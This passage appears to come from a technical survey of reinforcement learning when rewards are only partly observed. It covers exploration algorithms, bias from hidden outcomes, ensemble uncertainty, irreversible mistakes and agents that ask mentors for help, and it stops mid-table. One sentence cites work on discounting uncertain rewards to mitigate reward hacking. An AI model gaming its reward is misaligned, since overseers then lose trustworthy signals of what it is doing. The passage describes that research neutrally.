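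River Swim tests exploration alone, because the agent sees every reward. In the middle cells, a move to the right succeeds 35 per cent of the time, leaves the agent where it is 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise carries it back. The right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The left-hand end is easy to reach but gives a much smaller reward (0.1 in the main text, 0.01 in the appendix). Monitored MBIE-EB did significantly better than Directed-E² over 20,000 training steps.

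Bottleneck adds rewards that the agent can never see. This is the grid with the chest, the gold, the snake and some hidden cells that are as bad as the snake. Here the experimenters paired it with the Button monitor. The best cautious policy is to switch the monitor off if it starts on, then take the shortest path to the chest that avoids the snake and the hidden cells.

Monitored MBIE-EB learned this policy both when the working monitor showed every observable reward and when it showed them only 5 per cent of the time, though learning took much longer in the second case. In test episodes the agent gradually stopped entering the hidden cells and went to the chest every time, while Directed-E² kept visiting the hidden cells.

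That comparison puts Directed-E² at a disadvantage because its reward estimates in these runs started at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. It never observes rewards for the hidden cells, so it kept treating them as nearly harmless. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that with pessimistic initial estimates, it would eventually have converged to the minimax-optimal policy. An estimate that starts at −10 and never changes has the same effect as r_min, and it doesn't reduce exploration because Directed-E² explores on a schedule that ignores its estimates. Caution about hidden rewards therefore requires only the right starting value, so the case for the newer algorithm depends on its speed and the finite bound.

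In the appendix's fairer test, Directed-E² started from −10 in Bottleneck, and Monitored MBIE-EB still learned faster. The gap was widest with monitors that have many states and actions, such as N-Supporters and Level-Up. N-Experts, another of these, works like the Ask monitor except that the agent must ask whichever of four experts is present. Directed-E² visits every combination equally, so each extra expert slows it down. Lower observation probabilities also appeared to slow it more than they slowed Monitored MBIE-EB.

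#### When the agent knows the monitor

If an agent models the monitor separately, the designers can also give it a description of the monitor. In a further test, the experimenters told the agent the monitor's rewards, its transitions and the probability of seeing each reward. In observe episodes, the agent could then use the true observation probability instead of the upper bound U(N). With the 5 per cent button in Bottleneck, the agent needed about 30 per cent fewer steps on average to find the minimax-optimal policy.

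Part of the saving comes from not trying to observe LEFT's reward. If the designers tell the agent that this reward can never be observed, it has no reason to try even once. The agent also learned about as fast with four experts as with the simple Ask monitor, because it no longer had to learn how either monitor worked.

#### The 48 benchmarks

Kazemipour and colleagues then ran all 48 tests from the 2024 paper on Directed-E². Monitored MBIE-EB did better in 43 of them and about equally well in the other five. In the thesis, Kazemipour adds that the 95 per cent confidence intervals in those 43 tests don't overlap.

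This is strong evidence of faster learning, on tasks chosen by a rival algorithm's designers. However, the published curves cover only 20,000 training steps, while the 2024 experiments gave Directed-E² up to 600,000 for the hardest combination. Directed-E² visits everything equally often, so the shorter runs were bound to hurt its results. None of the 48 tasks contains a reward that can never be observed, so they test exploration but not caution. The evidence for the caution comes from one environment, Bottleneck, where the hidden cells really are as bad as the agent assumes.

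#### Taking the algorithm apart

Two weaker versions of the algorithm show what its parts contribute. The first is MBIE-EB with optimism about every unseen reward. It matched the full algorithm in a version of Bottleneck where the agent can see everything, but when there were hidden cells, it kept going back to them, as the agent that always goes LEFT does.

The second version, the agent described earlier that assumes the lowest reward but has no observe episodes, failed when the monitor worked only 5 per cent of the time. Only the full algorithm succeeded in every case.

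Neither test isolates the effect of the upper bound U(N). An agent whose observe episodes used only the count bonus would also try everything repeatedly, and might do nearly as well in such a small grid.

### From the proof to the program

The program that produced these results differs from the algorithm in the theorem.

| | In the theorem | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Observe episodes | A fixed number, all at the start | Up to log k of the first k episodes |
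| Bonus constants | Calculated from the size of the task, ε and δ | Tuned by hand, then raised slowly as visits accumulate |
| Planning | Solves the estimated model in full | 50 rounds of value iteration per episode, starting from the previous values |

The changes are reasonable, because a designer rarely has a particular ε and δ in mind and would prefer a policy that keeps improving, and because the theoretical constants would be unusable. For a task with 100 state-action pairs and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a β above 1,000, while the best reward in the grid is only 1. The experiments instead used 0.0005 multiplied by the square root of a factor that grows a little faster than the logarithm of the number of visits, which is too small for the theorem to apply to the program.

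The upper bound U(N) also becomes less strict. In the experiments, b is 0.05 times the same kind of factor, without the square root. After 1,000 visits to a state, b is 1.34, so the agent attributes a run of ⊥s to bad luck only if the run's probability is above 26 per cent. After 10,000 visits, the threshold is about 10 per cent. Both thresholds are looser than the 5 per cent used for LEFT.

One advantage of the logarithmic schedule over the constant in the theorem is that the agent never stops observing for good. If ρ is above zero and the agent can keep reaching the action, it will eventually see the reward, though the wait may be very long. In the ten-step example with log₂ k, a reward that appears once in 1,000 attempts takes about 100 observe episodes to show up, and the hundredth comes in episode 2⁹⁹.

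The experimenters avoided such waits by using a logarithm with base 1.005, which grows about 140 times as fast as log₂ k. This logarithm is larger than k until k reaches about 1,460, so the switching rule makes nearly all of the first 1,460 episodes observe episodes. An episode of River Swim always lasts 200 steps, so 20,000 training steps contain only 100 episodes. In Bottleneck, where an episode lasts at most 50 steps, the agent would begin to alternate within 30,000 steps only if its episodes averaged fewer than about 21 steps.

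If the experiments used the published settings, the agent spent most or all of its training observing, and the tests measured how good a plan it could make from what it had learned. Such tests are a fair way to compare how much two algorithms learn, but they give little evidence about how well the switching rule balances observing with earning reward, or how much reward the agent gives up during training.

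### The limits its authors name

Kazemipour and colleagues would prefer a single plan that weighs observing rewards against earning them to alternating between two plans. They compare their approach to early algorithms for ordinary MDPs, which also separated exploration from exploitation. A combined plan could let the agent observe an unseen reward along its way, without devoting a whole episode to it. It would also bring the algorithm closer to the stopping problem described earlier, in which the agent weighs each attempt against what it might gain.

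In the thesis, Kazemipour adds that the agent may have large regret if the hidden rewards are better than the minimum, and suggests an algorithm that treats unobservable rewards at random. One example would be the mix that goes LEFT 8.2 per cent of the time. It would give up the guarantee against the snake but have smaller regret if the chest is there.

The algorithm's main practical limit is that it relies on counting. It needs a finite list of states and actions, and it learns about each environment reward separately. A robot that uses a camera almost never encounters exactly the same state twice, so nearly all its counts would stay at zero or one, and the algorithm would assume the worst nearly everywhere. Kazemipour and colleagues suggest replacing the counts with pseudocounts, which estimate how familiar a state is from its resemblance to earlier ones. In 2026, Mohammedalamen and Bowling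 addressed larger state spaces with a reward model that can apply what the agent has seen in one state to another.

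## Estimating unseen outcomes from those that are seen

Once Monitored MBIE-EB has seen an action's reward, it plans with the average of the rewards it has seen. If an action has returned ⊥ on 95 attempts and a number on five, the agent acts as if the 95 rewards it missed were like the five it saw. Survey statisticians face the same problem when some people don't answer, and the economist Charles Manski developed a way to find what the visible results imply without assuming that the missing ones are similar.

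### Bounds on the true average

An action's true mean reward has a visible part and a hidden part:

true mean = v × visible average + (1 − v) × hidden average

Here v is the share of attempts on which the agent sees the reward. The agent can estimate everything on the right except the hidden average, which must lie between r_min and r_max. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the agent sees 80 per cent of them, which average 0.5. The visible part contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The hidden part contributes between −0.2 and 0.2, so the true mean lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

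| Share of rewards the agent sees | Possible true mean, if the visible average is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 50% | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| 5% | −0.925 to 0.975 |
| 0% (no visible average) | −1 to 1 |

More attempts make the estimates of v and the visible average more accurate, but they don't narrow the interval. With 80 per cent of rewards visible, the interval is still 0.4 wide after a million attempts. When no rewards are visible, it covers the whole range, which is −10 to 1 for LEFT, and a maximin agent plans with −10.

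An interval for an action's mean reward can be enough to make a choice. If UP has a reward of 0.1, an action with a mean between 0.2 and 0.6 is better, whatever the hidden rewards are. If UP has a reward of 0.4, either action could be better. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) uses this test to define the options that could be best, excluding an option only if its highest possible mean is below another option's lowest.

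In practice the intervals are often too wide to help, and they require outcomes to have known limits. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used such bounds for missing survey data in 1953 but gave them up because the results were often very conservative. Manski applied the idea to cause and effect in 1990.

A cautious agent relying on the lower bound would learn very little from a reward it rarely sees. Suppose LEFT shows its reward on 5 per cent of attempts, and the agent has seen the chest every time the reward was shown. The lower bound for LEFT is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−10) = −9.45, so the agent would still go UP, even after seeing the chest a thousand times. To make use of the rewards it has seen, the agent has to assume something about those it missed.

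The Mon-MDP model already assumes that the monitor does not affect the environment's reward. The true mean is therefore the same under every monitor, so the bounds from all of them apply at once. Suppose the owner shows the robot 80 per cent of its rewards, averaging 0.5, while a camera shows 70 per cent, averaging 0.9. The mean must lie between 0.2 and 0.6 according to the owner's figures, and between 0.33 and 0.93 according to the camera's. Together, they place it between 0.33 and 0.6.

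Economists call this an exclusion restriction. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, recommends adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one shrinks the bounds. Here, the camera reduces the width of the bounds from 0.4 to 0.27.

If the true mean is the same under both monitors, the visible averages of 0.5 and 0.9 can't both be right, however much data the robot collects. At least one monitor must be more likely to show some rewards than others because of their value.

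### When failures are easier to miss

Suppose the robot carries glasses, with a reward of 1 for delivering one and −1 for breaking one. The owner notices every delivery but only half of the breakages. If the robot breaks half of the glasses, 100 attempts give on average 50 visible successes, 25 visible failures and 25 ⊥s. The average of the visible rewards is (50 − 25)/75 = 0.33, while the true mean is 0. If using a tray has a known reward of 0.1, the robot will keep carrying glasses by hand, although the tray is better.

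More practice won't correct this, because another explanation fits the same record:

| | Failures are easier to miss | The owner misses results at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries per 100 attempts | 50 | 67 |
| Share of deliveries noticed | 100% | 75% |
| Share of breakages noticed | 50% | 75% |
| What the robot sees | 50 successes, 25 failures, 25 ⊥s | 50 successes, 25 failures, 25 ⊥s |
| True mean reward | 0 | 0.33 |

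The bounds allow for both, since they put the true mean between 0 and 0.5. If the robot knew that the owner misses half of the breakages, it could count each visible breakage twice and get the right answer, (50 − 50)/100 = 0. But it can't learn that fraction from its record.

Estimating hidden outcomes by the average of the visible ones means assuming that outcomes are "missing at random", so that hidden and visible outcomes have the same distribution. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that this assumption replaces the interval with a single estimate, but may make the result much less credible.

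The results in the Mon-MDP papers depend on this assumption, but the papers don't list it among their conditions. A truthful monitor can still violate it, because the monitor function takes the true reward as an input and can hide rewards according to their value. For example, a monitor that shows every delivery and hides half of the breakages counts as truthful because it never shows a false reward. The Semi-Random monitor has the same problem, since it always shows zeros and hides half of all other rewards. If an action has a reward of 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, the rewards visible under this monitor average 0.33, while the true average is 0.5.

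The robot with the glasses can meet the conditions in *Beyond Optimism* for learning an optimal policy and still end up with the wrong average, because the proof relies on a condition that isn't among them. Kazemipour and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent draws from one distribution is likely to be from its mean. They apply it to the rewards the agent has seen and take the mean of the distribution those rewards come from to be the true mean. This is valid only if, for a given joint state and action, a reward's value doesn't affect whether the agent sees it.

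The gap doesn't affect their experiments, because each action in their grids has a fixed reward, so a single observation gives the right value however selective the monitor is. With random rewards, a better description of the monitor can sometimes remove the bias. If the owner misses breakages only because they happen while he is in another room, the agent can keep separate records for when he is present and when he is away.

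### From one half of a room to the other

If the agent never sees any reward for an action, it can only estimate that reward from what it knows about other actions. The survey of partial identification gives a simple case, in which an outcome never falls as the dose rises. Suppose a robot has seen an average reward of 0.5 for giving a plant one cup of water and 0.8 for giving it three, but has never seen the reward for two. The average reward for two cups must lie between 0.5 and 0.8 if more water never does harm, an assumption that is false for plants that can be overwatered.

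Mohammedalamen and Bowling assume more broadly that rewards are similar in states that look similar. Their reward model is a neural network that predicts the reward from the environment's state and action. They train it only on rewards the agent has seen. A second network replaces the Q-table.

They tested this on a robot that waters plants in a 10×10 room. Eight plants stand at random positions and can be fully dry, partly dry or wet. Watering a dry or partly dry plant earns a reward of 1, watering a wet one earns −1, and watering the floor earns −0.2. At each step there is a 5 per cent chance that one plant becomes drier, and an episode lasts 100 steps. A table would need entries for more than 10¹⁸ states, so the agent will hardly ever see the same state twice.

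In the first task, the robot took a penalty of 0.2 when it asked to see its reward. With the reward model, it learned to water the plants and soon stopped asking. Two simpler methods did worse. The agent that counted ⊥ as zero reportedly asked all the time, and the one that discarded every ⊥ asked only when watering. The same methods did the opposite in the 2024 grids, and an agent that counts ⊥ as zero has no reason to accept a penalty for asking while it walks, so the paper may have swapped the two labels. Either way, both methods kept asking when they no longer needed to.

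In the half-room task, the robot sees its rewards only in the left half and can do nothing to see them in the right half. The reward model learned only from the left half, yet the robot watered plants properly in both halves and earned nearly the same reward in each. Mohammedalamen and Bowling attribute the small difference to the walls, which make some states on the right look unlike any on the left. The robot learned a near-optimal policy even though the task is unsolvable by the 2024 definitions.

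However, performance in the task with asking declined after about 6 million steps, and the robot began to ask again. In the half-room, performance declined in both halves after 5 to 7 million steps. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect that the networks lose their ability to adapt after long training, but they describe the evidence as preliminary.

### Why the impossibility results still hold

The half-room is unsolvable if each hidden reward can have any value regardless of the visible rewards. For example, the owner might want the plants on the right kept dry, so that watering them earns −1. The robot would observe the same data as before, learn the same reward model, and lose 1 each time it watered the plants on the right. It succeeded because the experimenters gave both halves of the room the same rewards.

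A reward model that generalizes rules out the other house by assumption, and that assumption comes from how the agent represents the state. A table has a separate entry for each position of the robot and the plants. The network's input is instead a view of the room from the robot's own position, and the reward model's input doesn't include whether monitoring is on, so a dry plant on the right looks much like one on the left. This helps the robot in the same way as in the parcel example, where it could add two known losses to get a third.

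The agent can check the assumption only where it sees rewards. For instance, it could leave some plants in the left half out of the training data and then test the model's predictions for them. Good predictions would show that the model works for new plants on the left, but they would be evidence about the right half only if the two halves are alike, which is what the agent needs to find out. A person who knows that all the plants belong to the same species has a better reason to trust the model.

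### Cacti and plants of unknown kinds

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then deliberately violated the assumption. They put four ordinary plants in the monitored half and four more, plus four cacti, in the other half. Watering a cactus gives a reward of −1, which the robot never observes. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call overgeneralization.

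The robot could tell the two kinds apart, since three numbers in the state describe each plant: 110 for an ordinary one and 011 for a cactus. A model much simpler than their network shows what can go wrong. Suppose it predicts the reward for watering as

−0.2 + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three numbers. The floor has the code 000, so its prediction is correct. To predict 1 for a dry ordinary plant, w₁ and w₂ must add up to 1.2. The data don't determine how to divide the 1.2 between them, and they leave w₃ completely open. The solution with the smallest weights is 0.6, 0.6 and 0. It predicts −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 for a cactus, because a cactus shares its middle digit with ordinary plants. Since leaving the cactus alone earns 0, the robot waters it.

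To make the agent more careful, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The models should agree where the data determine the answer but may differ elsewhere. The agent then plans for the k worst of N models, using the method described earlier.

In the test, the monitored half contained ordinary plants and cacti. The other half also contained four plants with codes the robot had never seen. The table shows how many times per episode the robot watered each kind, averaged over 30 runs.

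| Plant | One reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| New, 100 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| New, 111 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| New, 010 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| New, 001 and 101 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With one reward model, the robot watered 100 about as often as it watered ordinary plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that 100 looked like a "super-plant" because its code is the exact opposite of a cactus's. The simple linear model gives a similar pattern. After it has also learned that cacti earn −1, its solution with the smallest weights predicts 0.87 for 100, 0.07 for 111 and less than zero for the other three.

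Under the most cautious policy, 1-of-10, the robot watered 100 only 0.75 times per episode, less than a fifth as often as with one model. But most of this drop (2.78 of 3.26) came with the 10-of-10 policy, which uses the average of ten models and isn't cautious at all. The 95 per cent interval for the single model runs from 0.81 to 8.02, which suggests that some models led the robot to water this plant heavily and others hardly at all. Averaging evens out such differences. Caution still had some effect, since going from 10-of-10 to 1-of-10 reduced watering of 100 by 39 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary plants in the same half.

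The results show that the robot waters unfamiliar plants less, but not that it is right to do so. The paper doesn't state the reward for watering the new plants, and if they need water, the cautious robot lets them dry out. Under all four policies, the robot never watered 001 or 101, which could be overgeneralization in the other direction. The test also left out the case that had gone wrong, since the robot could now see the penalty for watering a cactus. The results don't show whether the 500 models would have disagreed about cacti if none had been in the monitored half.

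### When the models agree and are wrong

The cautious method works only if the models disagree where they are likely to be wrong. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows two ways this can fail when the data don't determine the answer.

For linear models that fit their data exactly, disagreement depends on the random weights they start with. Training changes only the combinations of weights that affect predictions on the data, and the rest keep their starting values. Young proved that the variance of the models' predictions for a new input x is

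α² ‖P x‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights and P x is the part of x that the training inputs don't cover. In an experiment with 256 models, the formula had a median error of 1.9 per cent.

The formula applies to the simple model of the plants and unseen cacti, where the predictions for a cactus average 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.22α. If α is 0.1, the lowest of ten predictions is 0.21 on average, so even a 1-of-10 agent waters the cactus. If α is 1, the lowest is −1.48 on average, and the agent doesn't water it. So with the same data, the agent's caution depends on α, which programmers usually choose to make training work well, not to reflect what they know about cacti.

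Disagreement can also disappear while the uncertainty remains. Suppose a designer trains several networks on many simulated houses, half with the chest behind LEFT and half with the snake. For a new house, the best prediction is 50 per cent for each object, and every network gives it after enough training. The networks' predictions then match, but it is still unknown which object is behind LEFT. Young tested a similar case with ensembles of eight networks. The true uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

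Other experiments from 2026 tested networks that predict how an environment will change. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that an ensemble's disagreement indicated which predictions had the largest errors, but less well far from the training data than near it. Even so, the models' own disagreement was still informative in two tests on new data. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble for a robot. Even after the researchers trained its members independently, a range that should have contained the true value 68 per cent of the time contained it only 15 per cent of the time for predictions 100 steps ahead. The original ensemble, whose members shared part of their network, was about twice as overconfident.

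Some evidence supports ensembles. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained several reward models on the same data to score a chatbot's answers, and found that they disagreed about the same answers. The paper concludes that this disagreement is meaningful variation and not just noise. However, all the models used the same frozen language model and differed only in a small final layer, so they could share any mistake that comes from the language model. Even if their disagreement isn't noise, the models may still agree on some wrong scores.

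*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when an ensemble or a group of human raters disagrees about it. The paper states the assumption this requires, which is that the measured uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be. Researchers can test this assumption where they have the true rewards, but an agent can't test it for LEFT or for the right half of the room.

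Young distinguishes between uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. The robot would learn nothing about cacti from another million steps in the monitored half, but it would learn a lot if the owner watched it water a cactus once.

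## When an attempt can do lasting harm

If the owner watches the robot water a cactus once, the robot loses 1 and learns not to do it again. The exploration methods described so far rely on attempts like this one, which may lower the agent's reward but don't stop it from continuing. The proof for Directed-E² assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, and Monitored MBIE-EB assumes that each episode starts afresh. Neither assumption holds if an attempt can permanently break the robot. If each attempt at LEFT had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the robot, an agent that made 59 attempts to find out whether it could observe the reward would have a 45 per cent chance of breaking itself.

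### A door that locks

Suppose the robot earns 0.5 at every step by going UP. Going LEFT takes it through a door into either a workshop, where the robot earns 1 at every step, or a pit, where it earns nothing. The robot sees all its rewards, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The table gives the robot's discounted return.

| | The robot can walk back out | The door locks behind it |
|---|---|---|
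| Always UP | 50 | 50 |
| LEFT, if the workshop is there | 100 | 100 |
| LEFT, if the pit is there | 49.5 | 0 |
| Chance of the workshop that makes LEFT worth trying | Above 1% | Above 50% |

In both cases, the robot learns what is behind the door after one attempt. But if the door locks, the robot can't act on what it has learned. An exploration bonus doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends on how little the agent knows and not on whether the agent could use what it learns.

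In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the simplest form of this problem "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so no agent can guarantee a good result. Researchers have avoided the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, by giving it enough knowledge to stay safe, or by letting it ask for help.

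Some guarantees implicitly assume recovery by comparing the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. A robot in the pit meets that standard, since no action would earn it more. The theorem for Monitored MBIE-EB makes the same kind of comparison.

### Why a guarantee of optimality forces the agent to take risks

An agent that is certain to meet even this lenient standard can be destroyed as a result, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their agent sees a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. It must be strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, the gap between its expected return and the best return available from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. This class of environments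 is much broader than the MDPs, because the rules may change over time and depend on everything that has happened so far.

Suppose a robot with this guarantee passes an open lift shaft every day. It has leaned over the edge ten times and will never do so again.

1. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the eleventh lean and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This world is bizarre, but a program can calculate it, so the guarantee covers it.
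2. The robot never leans an eleventh time, so it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
3. In the second world, one more lean would bring it the highest possible reward forever, and it keeps settling for less. It therefore never becomes optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee.

The robot must lean over an eleventh time, and by the same reasoning a twelfth. If each lean has a 1 per cent chance of sending it down the shaft, its chance of surviving is 37 per cent for 100 leans, 0.004 per cent for 1,000, and zero for infinitely many.

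The third step assumes that, in the real world, the agent's prospects never approach receiving the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. Without it, the agent might have nothing to gain from another lean, but they note that the known asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything even then.

Their theorem covers any event, not just falls. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can't reach any means of destroying itself has probably lost much of its ability to act. That label seems too strong for particular dangers, since an owner who permanently fences off the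 shaft also makes that fall inaccessible. A weaker guarantee, which only requires the average gap to shrink to zero, leads to almost the same conclusion. Neither theorem limits how long the agent might survive.

The argument depends on the class being broad. If the designer rules out worlds where leaning over a shaft brings paradise, the argument's first step fails and the robot can stop. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a question he could never settle because he never tried it.

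An agent that never sees the reward for LEFT can't have this guarantee, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

An agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior doesn't have the guarantee either, and it may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. With γ = 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start raises the agent's average discounted reward per step from 0.5 to 0.59. If the action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103, and trying it again is worth at most 0.46. The agent then never tries it again, even if the action would have started giving 1 at step 200. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop when further exploration isn't worth the risk.

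### Acting on the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) replace optimality with the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. The mentor can be a person or a program that people already trust. The agent sees its reward at every step. It starts with one prior over a list of world-models (how the environment might work) and another over mentor-models (how the mentor might act). It updates both with experience, and at each step it does the following:

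1. It keeps the most probable world-models until together they cover more than a share β of its belief.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected return in any model it has kept. It picks the plan for which this figure is highest, and the figure is then its pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
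4. If the mentor's figure beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

Suppose the agent is 97 per cent sure that the workshop is behind the locking door. With β at 0.95, the workshop model alone covers enough of its belief, so the agent plans to go LEFT. With β at 0.99, the agent also keeps the pit model, which makes the worst-case value of LEFT zero, so it plans to go UP. Unlike maximin over every possible reward, this rule lets a designer exclude sufficiently improbable worlds.

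The cautious agent may still defer to the mentor. If the workshop is worth 1, UP has a pessimistic value of 0.5. Suppose the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. When the agent draws the workshop world and a mentor who goes LEFT, it then defers 25 per cent of the time. If the mentor keeps going UP, the agent gradually becomes convinced that he would never go LEFT, and it stops deferring.

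#### What the pessimist guarantees

If the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's true policy, then with probability 1 the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. A separate theorem limits the chance that the agent itself ever causes an event that has never happened before. The event must be simple enough for the agent's world-models to detect, but nobody has to describe it to the agent.

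The proof uses a copy of the true world that behaves identically until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Before the event, no observation can distinguish the two. As long as the agent keeps the copy among its plausible models, any plan that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent picks something else or defers. The lift-shaft argument used an equally unfalsifiable world to force the agent to act, whereas this one makes the agent avoid the event.

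The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of the copy. If w is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1 per cent requires a β of 0.99999999. With β at 0.95, the formula gives 50,000, which is no limit at all. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while at first, which would raise the probability of the true world and of the copy together.

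The theorem applies to improvements as well as disasters, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent also avoids being the first to do something useful. The theorem also does not protect against events the mentor has already caused. The performance guarantees hold only in the limit, and the calculations are infeasible unless the set of world-models is very simple.

### Answering "I don't know"

An agent can recognize that it lacks the experience to answer a question without assigning a probability to every possible world. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) made this ability a formal requirement, known as KWIK learning. The learner must answer each question to within ε or reply "I don't know", even if an adversary chooses the questions. One inaccurate answer counts as failure, and the probability of failure over the whole run must be at most δ. The learner may reply "I don't know"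 only a limited number of times, and after each such reply it sees the outcome, possibly with noise.

In one example, a bar has several regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular other customer is there to keep the peace. The learner has to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With ten customers, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner makes a prediction when all the pairs not yet ruled out lead to the same one. Otherwise it answers "I don't know" and sees the outcome, which rules out at least one pair, so it gives this answer at most 89 times.

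When outcomes are noisy, the learner has to see more of them. To estimate a coin's chance of heads to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) tosses, or 185 when ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Forbidding mistakes can also force the learner to say "I don't know" very often. For one class of yes-or-no rules with 40 variables, a learner that may guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times.

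Li and colleagues use ⊥ for the learner's reply "I don't know", not for an unobserved reward. KWIK learning assumes that the learner gets an answer when it gives this reply. Because the agent never sees the outcome of LEFT, it would have to say "I don't know" about LEFT forever, which would break KWIK's limit on the number of such replies.

The framework identifies what the agent doesn't know but doesn't specify what the agent should do about it. In a route-finding example, Li and colleagues have the learner assume that a road with an unknown cost has zero cost, so that it tries the road and discovers a lower-cost route. This is optimism again, and it works because a bad road wastes only one trip. If a road might end in the pit, the learner needs another way to find out where it leads.

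### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the learner ask what a mentor would do. In their model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The learner never observes this payoff. When it asks for help, it sees only the mentor's action.

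The learner tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe. A high average payoff isn't enough, because a learner with a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total gap between the learner's and the mentor's chances to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. They also require the learner to ask the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps.

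"Local generalization" is the assumption that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what he would do now. Under this assumption, the loss in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations are numbers from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action that reveals nothing about the others. The learner has a million steps and asks the mentor 1,000 times. It must guess in at least 90 per cent of the sections, and it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. With L = 1, a wrong action carries only a 1/40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, but together these mistakes leave the learner about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe. A mentor who knows the right actions is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues proved in general that if the share of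 steps on which the learner asks shrinks to zero, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary, safe conditions. For example, the learner may know that the mentor brakes when the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance, but not know what that distance is.

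1. The learner gives each candidate policy a weight that depends on how well it matches the mentor's past answers, and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. It looks for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If even that situation is more than a set distance away, the learner asks, copies the mentor and stores his answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random now and then, to keep its weights accurate.

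The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check keeps the harm from each mistake small. Unlike a KWIK learner, this learner is allowed to answer wrongly, but only close to a situation where the mentor took the same action.

#### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper left open whether such a learner could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. The 2025 paper proves that it can, even with infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues measure regret by starting the mentor and the learner in the same place and letting each act separately. If the mentor reaches the workshop and the learner falls into the pit, the learner loses 1 at every later step.

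The learner doesn't use its rewards here either, so the guarantee holds for every reward function, even if the monitor returns ⊥ at every step. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that regret for LEFT must grow in proportion to n, because that result compares the agent with the best action, while this one compares it with the mentor.

Both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, but often only slightly. The rate depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The last column ignores constant and logarithmic factors.

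| Numbers per situation | Growth of regret and questions | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
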